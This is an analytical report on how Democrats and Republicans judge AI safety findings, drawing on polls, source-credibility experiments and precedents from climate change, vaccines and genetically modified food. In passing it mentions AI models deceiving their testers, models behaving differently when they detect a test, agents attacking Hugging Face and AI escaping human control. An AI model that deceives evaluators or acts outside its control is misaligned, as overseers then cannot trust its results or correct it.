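The AP-NORC question is more relevant than Pew's for deciding whether to cite a federal agency's test of a model, because it is about information rather than regulation. Fewer than half of either party trusted federal information even moderately, and the 8-point gap between the parties could be due to chance. The poll had 1,036 respondents and a margin of error of 4.1 points, so if each party made up about half the sample, the margin for the gap would be about 8 points. An agency's name alone would probably add little credibility with either party, and less with Democrats than it did two years earlier.

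Neither party's politicians have a clear advantage as sources on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll published in mid-September. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports a small Democratic lead in early October, though many people trusted neither party or were unsure. Navigator is a progressive polling project, and the difference between two pollsters is poor evidence that opinion changed in those weeks.

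### Companies

Trust in AI companies also became partisan between 2024 and 2026. In Pew's data, the share of people with low confidence in the companies fell 7 points among Republicans and rose 6 points among Democrats, while the national figure stayed at 59%. Democrats went from being 1 point less likely than Republicans to have low confidence to being 12 points more likely. Neither party runs these companies, so if people's trust depended only on which party was in government, their views of the companies should not have changed.

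People may instead judge a company by how close it seems to the party in power. The Harris Poll reputation scores that Axios published are consistent with this idea. OpenAI's partisan gap grew from 1 point to 12 in two years, and the gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened. John Gerzema, the chief executive of The Harris Poll, says that big technology companies had leaned left for a decade, and that every AI company in the group except Anthropic has since shifted to the right.

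Anthropic, whose partisan gap was only 1 point, had clashed with the administration over safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. AI companies with smaller partisan gaps generally had better reputations, and Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 companies while OpenAI ranked 68th. A presenter could reasonably guess that a finding from Anthropic would divide an audience by party less than one from OpenAI. But these scores measure a company's general reputation, and someone can like a company's products without believing its research.

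Closeness to the administration may not be the only cause of distrust. In the same survey, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. People who expect AI to reduce their income have a reason to distrust the companies that make it, whoever is president.

AI executives are unpopular among young adults even without a partisan explanation. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, describes an August poll in which CNBC asked more than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%. Seventy percent said they didn't trust Elon Musk, who runs xAI and is a Trump ally, and 69% said the same of OpenAI's Sam Altman. The coverage does not split the results by party.

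### Scientists

A single question about trust in scientists would miss the distinction that matters to Carol. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center use a scale with 13 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. The statements measure five things:

- *Credibility* is whether scientists seem competent and trustworthy and share the respondent's values.
- *Prudence* includes whether their work avoids unintended consequences.
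- *Unbiasedness* is whether they keep their own biases out of their conclusions.
- *Self-correction* includes whether they catch mistakes and take responsibility for them.
- *Benefit* is whether their work helps the country and the respondent.

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used the scale to compare AI scientists with climate scientists and scientists in general. The table shows some of the average scores, where higher is more favorable.

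| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Bias in their own area | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.37 |
| Benefit to the country | 3.37 | 3.50 | 3.87 |

AI scientists had worse overall ratings than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because people thought their work was causing unintended consequences. They scored 0.68 points lower for trustworthiness than for competence, compared with a difference of 0.21 points for climate scientists and 0.35 for scientists in general. People rated AI scientists no worse than climate scientists at catching mistakes.

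Political ideology made less difference to views of AI scientists than to views of climate scientists or scientists in general. Liberals rated all three groups more favorably than conservatives did, but the gap was only 0.28 points for AI scientists in 2025, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Ideology explained 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists, 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists. Watching Fox News was associated with lower ratings of climate scientists and scientists in general, but had no detectable association with ratings of AI scientists in 2025.

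Walter and colleagues conclude that AI had not yet been "politicized", although they measured what researchers who study parties would call polarization. Their result is also a limited guide to 2026, because the last interviews were in February 2025, just after Trump took office, and the groups compared are liberals and conservatives rather than Democrats and Republicans. Eom and colleagues found in an October 2025 survey that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party, even though supporters of both parties saw similar risks in AI.

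The biggest problem is that most people asked about "AI scientists" presumably think of the people who build AI, while safety researchers are a small and less familiar group. Someone who gives AI scientists a low score for unintended consequences may be especially willing to believe a safety researcher who has found one, but could also be suspicious of everyone in the field. The study cannot show which reaction is more common, so a presenter should explain whether a researcher builds the system, tests it for the builder or tests it independently.

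A researcher's fame is unlikely to help persuade people. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that the public mostly encounters scientists in the news and on screen, and often cannot name a living one. *Public perception of scientists* cites earlier research in which conservatives viewed scientific research positively but the scientific community negatively. For such an audience, it may be better to begin with what the researchers did than with who they are.

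The parties also differ slightly on who should pay for AI research. Eom and colleagues found that 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding, while 57% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans supported industry funding. Republicans were therefore more comfortable with companies paying than with the government paying, but this preference about funding does not show that they would believe an industry-funded result more readily.

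### Outside figures

People who neither make nor regulate AI, such as clergy, might seem like ideal messengers. A test by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption, appears to support this. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters quotations from five public figures.

| Speaker | What the quotation argues | Voters who agreed |
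|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and undermines America | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will greatly improve life through faster scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, an investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

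The researchers hid the speakers' names, so voters were responding only to the words, and the results don't show whether Americans trust the pope more than Altman on AI. The pope made a mild request that engineers be morally careful, while Hawley made the sweeping accusation that AI undermines America. That difference alone could explain why the pope's quotation did better.

Hiding the speakers' names was a sensible way to find out which arguments appeal to people. Measuring trust in the speakers would require showing everyone the same sentence and changing only the name. Hawley's name might raise agreement among Republicans and lower it among Democrats, leaving overall agreement at 44%. Toscano and Stone do not report agreement with the quotations by party, so it is also unknown how much the words alone appealed to each party's supporters.

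### Experiments that change the source

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), published by the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans that varied the source of claims about AI while keeping the content nearly the same. Some participants read that AI could greatly reduce energy use in buildings, and others read that AI's own electricity use could rival that of whole countries. Each text credited its claims to either a scientific source or a news article. A control group read nothing.

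On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to the news. The positive text raised it by 20 and 21 points, respectively. The source significantly affected only one of 14 outcomes, whether people would prefer an AI-enabled fridge. Sources were compared twice for each outcome, once for the positive text and once for the negative, so one or two differences of that size would be expected by chance.

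The source made almost no difference to how much people learned from a short text, even though people said they trusted scientists much more than the news media. Asked beforehand to rate their trust in information from each source from 0 to 100, the control group gave scientists an average of 74 and the news media 47. The news version may have gained credibility from the science, since it gave the same detailed figures. Brodeur and colleagues did not report results by party or test a company or government agency as the source.

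A source can lose much more influence when people learn that it favors the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held views on the economy that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one of these views with ChatGPT, which tried to change it in three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups:

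- One group received no warning.
- One read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct them, without naming a direction.
- One read that ChatGPT's training data might bias it against their side of politics.
- One read the same partisan warning with facts about Altman's donations and statements, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken view by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, so the loss of persuasion was

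(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 40%. The weaker partisan warning cut persuasion by 23%, and the warning of bias in no particular direction had no detectable effect. The share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken view fell from 34% without a warning to 22% with the strongest one. Responses did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

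People who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison regard this as closest to motivated reasoning, in which people defend their party's side. But they could also have been sensibly checking the argument more carefully after hearing that the speaker was biased. Either way, most of the persuasive effect remained. This agrees with Tappin and colleagues' finding that people can still learn from arguments that their party's leader opposes.

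Together, the two experiments suggest that whose side an audience thinks a source is on may matter more than the source's profession. They are only indirect evidence about AI safety research, because one used a chatbot as the source and economics as the subject, and the other concerned energy use. Both showed paid online participants a message only once. A president who repeats an accusation for months could do more damage than a single paragraph, or people could stop responding to it after hearing it often.

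### Reasons for distrust that don't depend on party

AI companies do much of the research on their own products. They have access to unreleased models and internal records that outsiders lack, so others could hardly produce some of their findings. But a company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, so it can mislead people without saying anything false.

Suppose a company tests a model for deception in 20 situations and catches it deceiving in three. If the company publishes only the other 17 results, every published number will be accurate, but the model will appear never to deceive. A company that wanted to advertise its model's power could instead publish only the three alarming results. Readers would need to know that the company ran 20 tests, whichever party they supported.

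Employees and outside evaluators can reveal what a company leaves out, if they are free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He says talking to METR was his job.

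The public statements aren't enough to determine who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, including some that would be dangerous to publish, and it can fairly discipline staff who mishandle them. It could also use the same policies to suppress bad news. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the absence of complaints from OpenAI's staff is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Someone presenting OpenAI's research should describe the dispute accurately without treating either account as established.

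### What can make a source more believable

Independent testing could persuade even Ben, who raised his estimate of the probability that the model deceives its testers only from 20% to 22% when the company reported deception. Suppose an outside team repeats the test and also finds deception. Ben thinks this team would report deception 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, his estimate should rise from 22% to about 72%.

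If the company had chosen and paid the team, Ben might think it would confirm the company's story half the time even if the model were honest. Replacing 10% with 50% leaves him at about 34%. The test and its result are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how independent he thinks the tester is. When companies hire outside auditors, as their accord with the administration calls for, people like Ben will want to know who picked the auditors, what they could examine and whether they could publish without permission.

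Independent testing helps less if the audience thinks the tester belongs to the other party. A federal institute would be independent of OpenAI, but many Democrats would distrust it under Trump. A team that includes both critics and supporters of the administration, or two separate teams with different politics, might reassure more people. This is a guess based on the experiment with ChatGPT, in which perceived partisan bias made people less receptive.

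Disclosing who funded the research helps people decide how much to discount a claim, and sometimes they should believe the claim less afterwards. The facts about Altman's donations in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment were accurate, and the group that read them was less persuaded than people who received no warning. However, adding the donations and photograph to the weaker partisan warning made little further difference. The general warning about bias did not detectably reduce persuasion, so presenters can probably admit a test's ordinary limitations with little risk. Hiding a financial or political connection is riskier, because an opponent can reveal it later.

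Statements against a source's interest help persuade an audience only if the audience agrees that they harm the source. Ben would not count a company's report that its model is dangerously clever as an admission, because it makes the product look powerful. He might count a report that the company left a security flaw open for months, because it makes the company look careless.

Actions that go against a source's own interests may work in a similar way. Anthropic had a good reputation with both parties after it defied the administration, which is consistent with this. But this is only one company, and Axios does not report whether the dispute improved its reputation.

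These experiments changed the source's profession or raised doubts about its politics and measured the effect, but none tested a way to repair trust. In response to public unease, Walter and colleagues recommend transparent, ongoing assessment of how well AI regulation works, but they did not test whether this raises trust. In principle, independent testing has the strongest case because it supplies new evidence as well as reassurance.

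*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risks from an AI system, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. To compare the parties, an American version could present one real finding as coming from a company alone, from a company with an auditor it hired, or from a team the company did not choose. The differences in how much Democrats and Republicans believed each version would show whether independent testing makes the finding more believable to both parties or only to the one that already trusts the tester.

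## Using the record of climate change, vaccines and other disputed science

Few experiments test how each party responds to AI safety research, so people often predict the response from older disputes. Their prediction depends on which dispute they choose. Scientists' warnings about climate change became partisan, and a common argument is that warnings about AI will too. Scientists also disagree with much of the public about genetically modified food, but that dispute has stayed largely non-partisan, so someone who used it as the precedent would make the opposite prediction.

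A comparison with an earlier dispute is more useful if it states what divided the public in that case, because readers can then check whether the same conditions hold for AI. For example, if Republicans came to doubt climate science because they disliked the proposed remedies, the lesson applies to AI only where they also dislike the remedies proposed for AI.

### How Americans divided over climate change

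Republicans and Democrats were similarly concerned about climate change when it first attracted political attention about 30 years ago, according to Egan and Mullin's *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*. McCright and Dunlap's *Polarization on Global Warming* (2011) examined a later period, using Gallup polls that surveyed at least 1,000 adults every March from 2001 to 2010. The table shows the shares who thought the effects of global warming had already begun.

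| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |

The national figure fell only slightly over the decade, from 54% to 50%. It fell 20 points among Republicans and rose 9 points among Democrats, so about two-thirds of the widening gap between the parties came from Republicans.

Politicians seem to have divided first. McCright and Dunlap cite a 2007 National Journal poll of members of Congress, in which 95% of the 41 Democrats but 13% of the 31 Republicans agreed that human-caused warming was proven beyond reasonable doubt. This 82-point gap was more than three times the gap among voters that year, although the questions differed. McCright and Dunlap argue that voters were hearing two accounts, one from scientists, environmental groups and Democratic leaders, and the other from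 contrarians, conservative think tanks and Republican leaders. University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax* (2020) reports that partisan voices came to dominate climate news coverage over 30 years and that their messages grew further apart.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, conclude that Democratic leaders' statements caused a backlash that made Republicans more skeptical of climate change. They measured climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014 using nearly 200 polls, and used software to measure what party leaders were saying in the news. Skepticism, including among Republicans, changed along with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. Polls and news coverage could both have been responding to something else, so they also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans.

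George Marshall, in a reply in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, puts more weight on organized deniers, who can tell the most compelling story because their claims don't have to pass peer review. Both explanations could be right, since think tanks may have supplied the arguments against climate science while the prominence of Democrats gave Republicans a reason to want them.

Possible Democratic presidential candidates were talking about technology much more in 2026. If there is a similar backlash over AI, this could have reduced Republican concern, as could Trump's talk of a hoax. But a backlash requires Republicans to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, and they have also heard Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon and Ron DeSantis call for limits on AI companies.

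Politicians' words influence public opinion in some scientific disputes but not all. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate skepticism among conservatives but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Those doubts presumably come from religious teaching at home and at church. Hardly anyone grew up with a view about whether AI models deceive their testers, so AI is probably closer to climate change in this respect.

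### Why knowledge did not close the gap

McCright and Dunlap found that Democrats and Republicans with college degrees disagreed more about climate change than those without. Across the decade, the gap between the parties was 19 points among people without a degree and 34 points among graduates. It was 42 points among people who said they understood global warming very well. If the public simply lacked information, the gap should have been smaller among educated people.

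People can misjudge how much they understand, so Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested scientific knowledge and skill with numbers in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*. Overall, scores had little relation to concern about climate change. According to Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, less concerned people answered an average of 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly, and more concerned people answered 12.3. But the people with the highest scores were the most polarized by cultural values.

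Kahan and colleagues explain this as a conflict of interest. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. People who reason well may therefore use that skill to defend their group's view, which is called identity-protective reasoning. A less troubling explanation is that people who know a lot about science also tend to know more about politics, including what their own side thinks. A survey that measures each person only once cannot easily distinguish these explanations.

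Knowledge does not seem to divide people over a question that isn't already partisan. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used a national survey to examine six topics. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, people with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided by politics over climate change, and by both politics and religion over stem cell research, the big bang and human evolution. This pattern did not appear for genetically modified food.

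Teaching people how AI models are tested is unlikely to create a partisan gap in belief in AI safety research, though it may not close one that party leaders have already opened. To see whether that has happened with AI, a pollster could give respondents a short quiz about AI. If the gap between Democrats and Republicans were much wider among high scorers than low scorers, AI would be following the same pattern as climate change.

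### When people dislike the remedy

*Solution aversion* is the tendency to deny a problem because its proposed remedy is unwelcome. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, suggest that it explains part of Republicans' skepticism about environmental science. In the experiment described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), Democrats and Republicans read that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees during the century, and then about a policy to address the warming. Among Republicans, 22% believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. The policy made no difference to Democrats' belief.

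Liberals responded similarly when they objected to the remedy. In an experiment about violent home break-ins, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down how often these happen if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If 40 Republicans read about each climate policy, which is a guess, the margin of error for the 33-point difference would be about 20 points. The effect is probably real, but it could be much smaller than reported.

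People who react this way aren't necessarily being irrational. They may suspect that the speaker wanted the policy all along, much as Ben discounted the AI company's report because he doubted its motives.

Solution aversion can affect belief in AI safety research only if an audience connects the research with a remedy it dislikes. Regulation was the most familiar remedy for climate change for decades, while the remedies for AI are more varied. A Republican has more reason to doubt the Hugging Face attack after learning of it from a speech for Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence than from a report on the 30-day model assessments that Trump requested. Democrats might be more doubtful if the proposed remedy gave the Trump administration more control over AI companies. These predictions come from the older experiments, and nobody appears to have tested them with an AI finding.

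### Two similar vaccines, and a pandemic

The hepatitis B and HPV (human papillomavirus) vaccines each protect against a virus that can spread through sex and cause cancer. In a 2013 article in Science, Dan Kahan argued that Americans reacted differently to the two vaccines because they first heard about them in different ways.

Federal advisers recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991. States gradually began requiring it for school or childcare, with little publicity, and most parents heard about it from a pediatrician. By the 2000s about nine in ten young children were getting it. Many parents first heard about the HPV vaccine, by contrast, in a political argument about teenage sex, parental rights and a drug company's profits. Regulators approved it in 2006 for girls and young women only, and its manufacturer, Merck, lobbied states to require it for schoolgirls. In 2007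 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered the vaccine for girls entering sixth grade, and the state legislature overturned the order within months.

The comparison is persuasive but doesn't isolate the effect of publicity. However they heard about the vaccine, parents may think about sex when a doctor offers the HPV vaccine for their 11-year-old, but probably not when a doctor offers a different vaccine for their newborn.

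Mills and St. Clair's essay in Issues in Science and Technology suggests why the pediatrician mattered. They borrow Anthony Giddens's idea of "access points", meetings where ordinary people can judge for themselves whether an expert is competent and honest. AI safety research has few of these. Most people hear about it from the news, companies and politicians, much as parents heard about the HPV vaccine. The closest equivalent to a family doctor might be the IT staff at work.

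Even the hepatitis B vaccine became a political issue. In December 2025, federal vaccine advisers appointed by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. voted to end the recommendation that every baby get a dose at birth.

The COVID-19 pandemic reduced Republicans' confidence in scientists in general. Mills and St. Clair cite Pew surveys in which the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell by 11 points after the pandemic began, to 76%. The fall was steepest among Republicans, who were still 22 points behind Democrats in 2024. Doubts about older vaccines accompanied doubts about the COVID-19 vaccines. In a July 2024 Gallup poll, Republicans were 26 points more likely than Democrats to say that vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent.

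Republicans also turned against the pharmaceutical industry. According to Gallup, the share with a positive view of it fell from 45% in 2020 to 13% in 2023, while the Democratic share was 23% in both years. A general dislike of government cannot explain that fall. Mills and St. Clair suggest that people had become wary of powerful institutions, public or private, that seemed indifferent or hostile to them. They add that distrustful people have been moving to the right and trusting people to the left, so some of the partisan gap may reflect changes in who belongs to each party.

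Distrust of scientists could spread to AI researchers without any politician mentioning AI, although in early 2025 ideology still explained much less of people's views of AI scientists than of climate scientists. The effect of such distrust on belief in AI risk is also unclear. During the pandemic, scientists recommended new vaccines, so people who distrusted scientists feared the vaccines. Scientists both build AI and warn about it, so distrust could lead people to doubt the warnings or to fear the technology. In a 2024 survey by the communications company Edelman, right-leaning Americans were 41 points more likely than left-leaning ones to be hesitant about or resistant to a group of innovations that included AI. Distrust of experts may therefore have helped make Republicans the more worried party in 2023.

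### Genetically modified food

Scientists and the public can disagree without the public dividing along party lines. In a 2014 Pew survey, 88% of members of a large American scientific association said genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Drummond and Fischhoff found that opinion on genetically modified food did not follow the partisan pattern of opinion on climate change.

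One likely reason is that party leaders seldom took opposing sides. Congress passed a national labeling law for genetically modified food in 2016 with votes from both parties. But politicians may have avoided the subject because it divided their own voters, in which case their silence was partly a result of public opinion. Worried shoppers could also buy something else without waiting for a law. AI is more likely to remain a political question because people who choose not to use a chatbot can still be attacked by somebody else's AI agents.

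Genetically modified food is also a poor model for getting the public to weigh evidence fairly. Most people didn't accept what scientists had found about it, even though neither party had made it a cause.

### Checking the conditions for AI

The table compares these cases with AI as it stood in December 2026.

| Case | Expert agreement | Visible harm | Who bears the cost of action | Industry's position | When parties took sides |
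|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Nearly complete that humans cause it | Gradual, and hard to see in a single event | Fossil fuel companies, their workers and energy users | Many fossil fuel companies funded doubt | Leaders from the 1990s; voters mostly after 2001 |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | Strong | Liver disease, often decades later | Families, insurers and public programs | Manufacturers supported it | Not for about 30 years |
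| HPV vaccine | Strong | Cancer, decades later | Families, insurers and public programs | Merck lobbied for mandates | Argument began within months, partly inside the Republican Party |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Strong that they prevent severe illness | Many deaths within months | Taxpayers, and people under mandates | Manufacturers supported them | During the pandemic |
| Genetically modified food | Strong that approved foods are safe | No established harm from eating them | Seed companies, farmers and food makers | Opposed strict labeling | Mostly never |
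| AI | Strong on some findings, weak on extinction | Scams and break-ins, but no catastrophe | Developers, investors and people who would benefit from AI | Divided; some developers warn of catastrophe | From 2025, with both parties split internally |

The biggest difference between AI and climate change is probably what the industry says about the danger. Oil companies profited from denying climate change, so people who distrust large corporations have a reason to believe climate scientists. But some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from AI companies, so the same distrust can be a reason to doubt the danger. Campaigners therefore can't assume that the left will believe AI warnings because it believes climate warnings.

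The parties' positions on AI are also less settled. In every year that McCright and Dunlap studied, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say global warming had begun, whereas the more worried party on AI changed between 2023 and 2026. It could change again, especially if a different party takes the White House. But the gap between the parties can also grow quickly. The climate gap took until 2006 to reach 25 points, while some polls on AI found gaps nearly that large within about a year of the parties being level.

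### Messages about expert agreement

Climate campaigners often tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This is a *consensus message*, which is meant to change what people believe by correcting their idea of what experts believe. It can work only if experts agree and the public underestimates how much they agree.

Both conditions held in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). The 10,527 participants initially underestimated the 97% figure by an average of 12 points. The message raised their estimates by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average person who read it gave a higher estimate than about 68% of those who had not. It strengthened people's own beliefs about climate change by at most 0.10 standard deviations, which puts the average reader's belief above that of only about 54% of non-readers.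 The message did not directly increase support for public action.

The consensus message worked better on people who had underestimated the consensus, including people on the right and people with less trust in climate scientists. That is encouraging for anyone addressing a skeptical audience, though the participants were online volunteers and 68% had a university degree. Telling some participants that 88% of climate experts also consider the situation a crisis had no additional effect.

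American results are similarly modest. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 people. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but the effects differed little between the parties and so would do little to narrow the gap between them. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. Reinhart and Pobis (2026), in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, report that consensus messages did most to persuade people that temperatures have risen.

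AI experts don't agree enough about existential risk for a campaign to honestly claim a consensus. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a danger can deserve study even if people exaggerate it. A campaigner who quoted only the first figure, or an opponent who quoted only the second, would be accurate but misleading.

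The answers depended heavily on the experts' jobs. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Counting only safety researchers would produce a near-consensus, but people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it. However, the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they may never have looked into them because they weren't worried.

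Only about 10% of the experts Field contacted responded, and the survey predates the break-ins of 2026. Some of the 42% who agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about may well have changed their minds. A new survey might find more agreement, but a speaker would need its results before claiming that.

Consensus messages could still be useful for narrower claims. Nearly all AI experts would presumably accept that chatbots sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but a message saying so would correct little misunderstanding, because two-thirds of the public already accept that AI may give wrong answers. A better candidate might be the claim that some models behave differently when they identify a situation as a likely test, which fewer people have heard. Someone would first have to ask a representative group of specialists whether they agree with that exact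 claim, and then ask the public to guess how many do.

### Likening AI to climate change or nuclear weapons

A speaker who compares AI to climate change is using a familiar problem to explain an unfamiliar one. The comparison has merit because in both cases specialists warn of a danger that could become much worse, and a company or country that acts alone bears the cost while others share the benefit.

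The argument against comparing AI risk to climate change is that the comparison can also make AI safety look like one party's cause. Carol, who leans Republican, has spent years hearing Democrats call for action on climate change and Republicans dismiss the concern as alarmism. If a speaker says that AI is the new climate change, she may conclude that worrying about AI is for Democrats and that the remedy will be higher bills and more regulation. The comparison could then produce both a backlash and solution aversion. It also falsely implies that experts agree about AI catastrophe as much as they do about the causes of climate change.

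Nuclear weapons are less closely tied to one party. The 2023 expert warning put extinction from AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. Republicans can also look to Ronald Reagan, who signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The treaty let each side inspect the other, which makes it a useful precedent for answering the objection that China would never stop.

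But the comparison with nuclear weapons can support the opposite policy. Many Americans believe that their country's large nuclear arsenal kept them safe, and someone who thinks of AI in the same way may want to build it faster. The comparison is also inaccurate in important respects, because governments control nuclear weapons and can count missiles, while private companies build AI, sell it to the public and can copy it easily.

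There is little evidence about how either comparison affects Democrats and Republicans. No published experiment appears to present the same AI finding with a climate comparison, a nuclear comparison and no comparison. Merkley and Stecula's work makes it plausible that a comparison to a cause associated with Democrats would put Republicans off. However, Voelkel and colleagues found that messages about climate change itself persuaded Republicans about as well as Democrats, which is evidence against the strongest version of that worry. The signatures on the 2023 statement show that many experts found the nuclear comparison acceptable, but not how voters respond to it.

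Pandemics, the other danger in the statement, may no longer be a neutral comparison after COVID-19. Some people instead liken AI development to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. That might appeal to Republicans who blame such research for the pandemic, but it could make AI safety look like a right-wing cause, as the climate comparison could make it look like a left-wing one. Using a different comparison for each audience would also be risky, because one party's supporters could see a recording of a speech meant for the other's.

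## Wording a finding for readers of both parties

A presenter needs one description of a finding that lets supporters of both parties judge it fairly. The main choices are what to put first, whether to rely on an event or an expert, how to express uncertainty and whether to mention a policy. Much of the research on these choices comes from people who want the public to act on AI risk. Their results are useful, but a message that gets people to sign a petition may not help them judge whether a finding is true.

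### What to put first

People who warn about AI disagree over whether to open with human extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue against it. All four work for campaigning or policy organizations (the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations). They argue that warnings of extinction fail because people become defensive when reminded of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

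In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. A question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about

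1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,500 times.

Jobs was the strongest theme, and the children theme also did well. Existential risk had the lowest score overall. It came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues summarize it as the weakest theme "across all demographics".

The messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so a danger doesn't have to be mild or familiar to interest people. A researcher with a finding about AI and biological weapons could probably describe it to Republicans without starting with jobs.

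The scores are relative. Every question produces one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" answer, so some themes have to score badly even if all 18 messages would get people to act. The survey also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Trippenbach and colleagues' argument could still hold, because they knew of earlier polls in which about 60% were concerned and argued that this concern had not led to action.

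But their own reasoning suggests that the result could change. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, they explain, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. AI had no comparable precedent in 2025. The break-ins of 2026 were far less terrible, but they gave people real events to think of when they hear that AI could escape human control.

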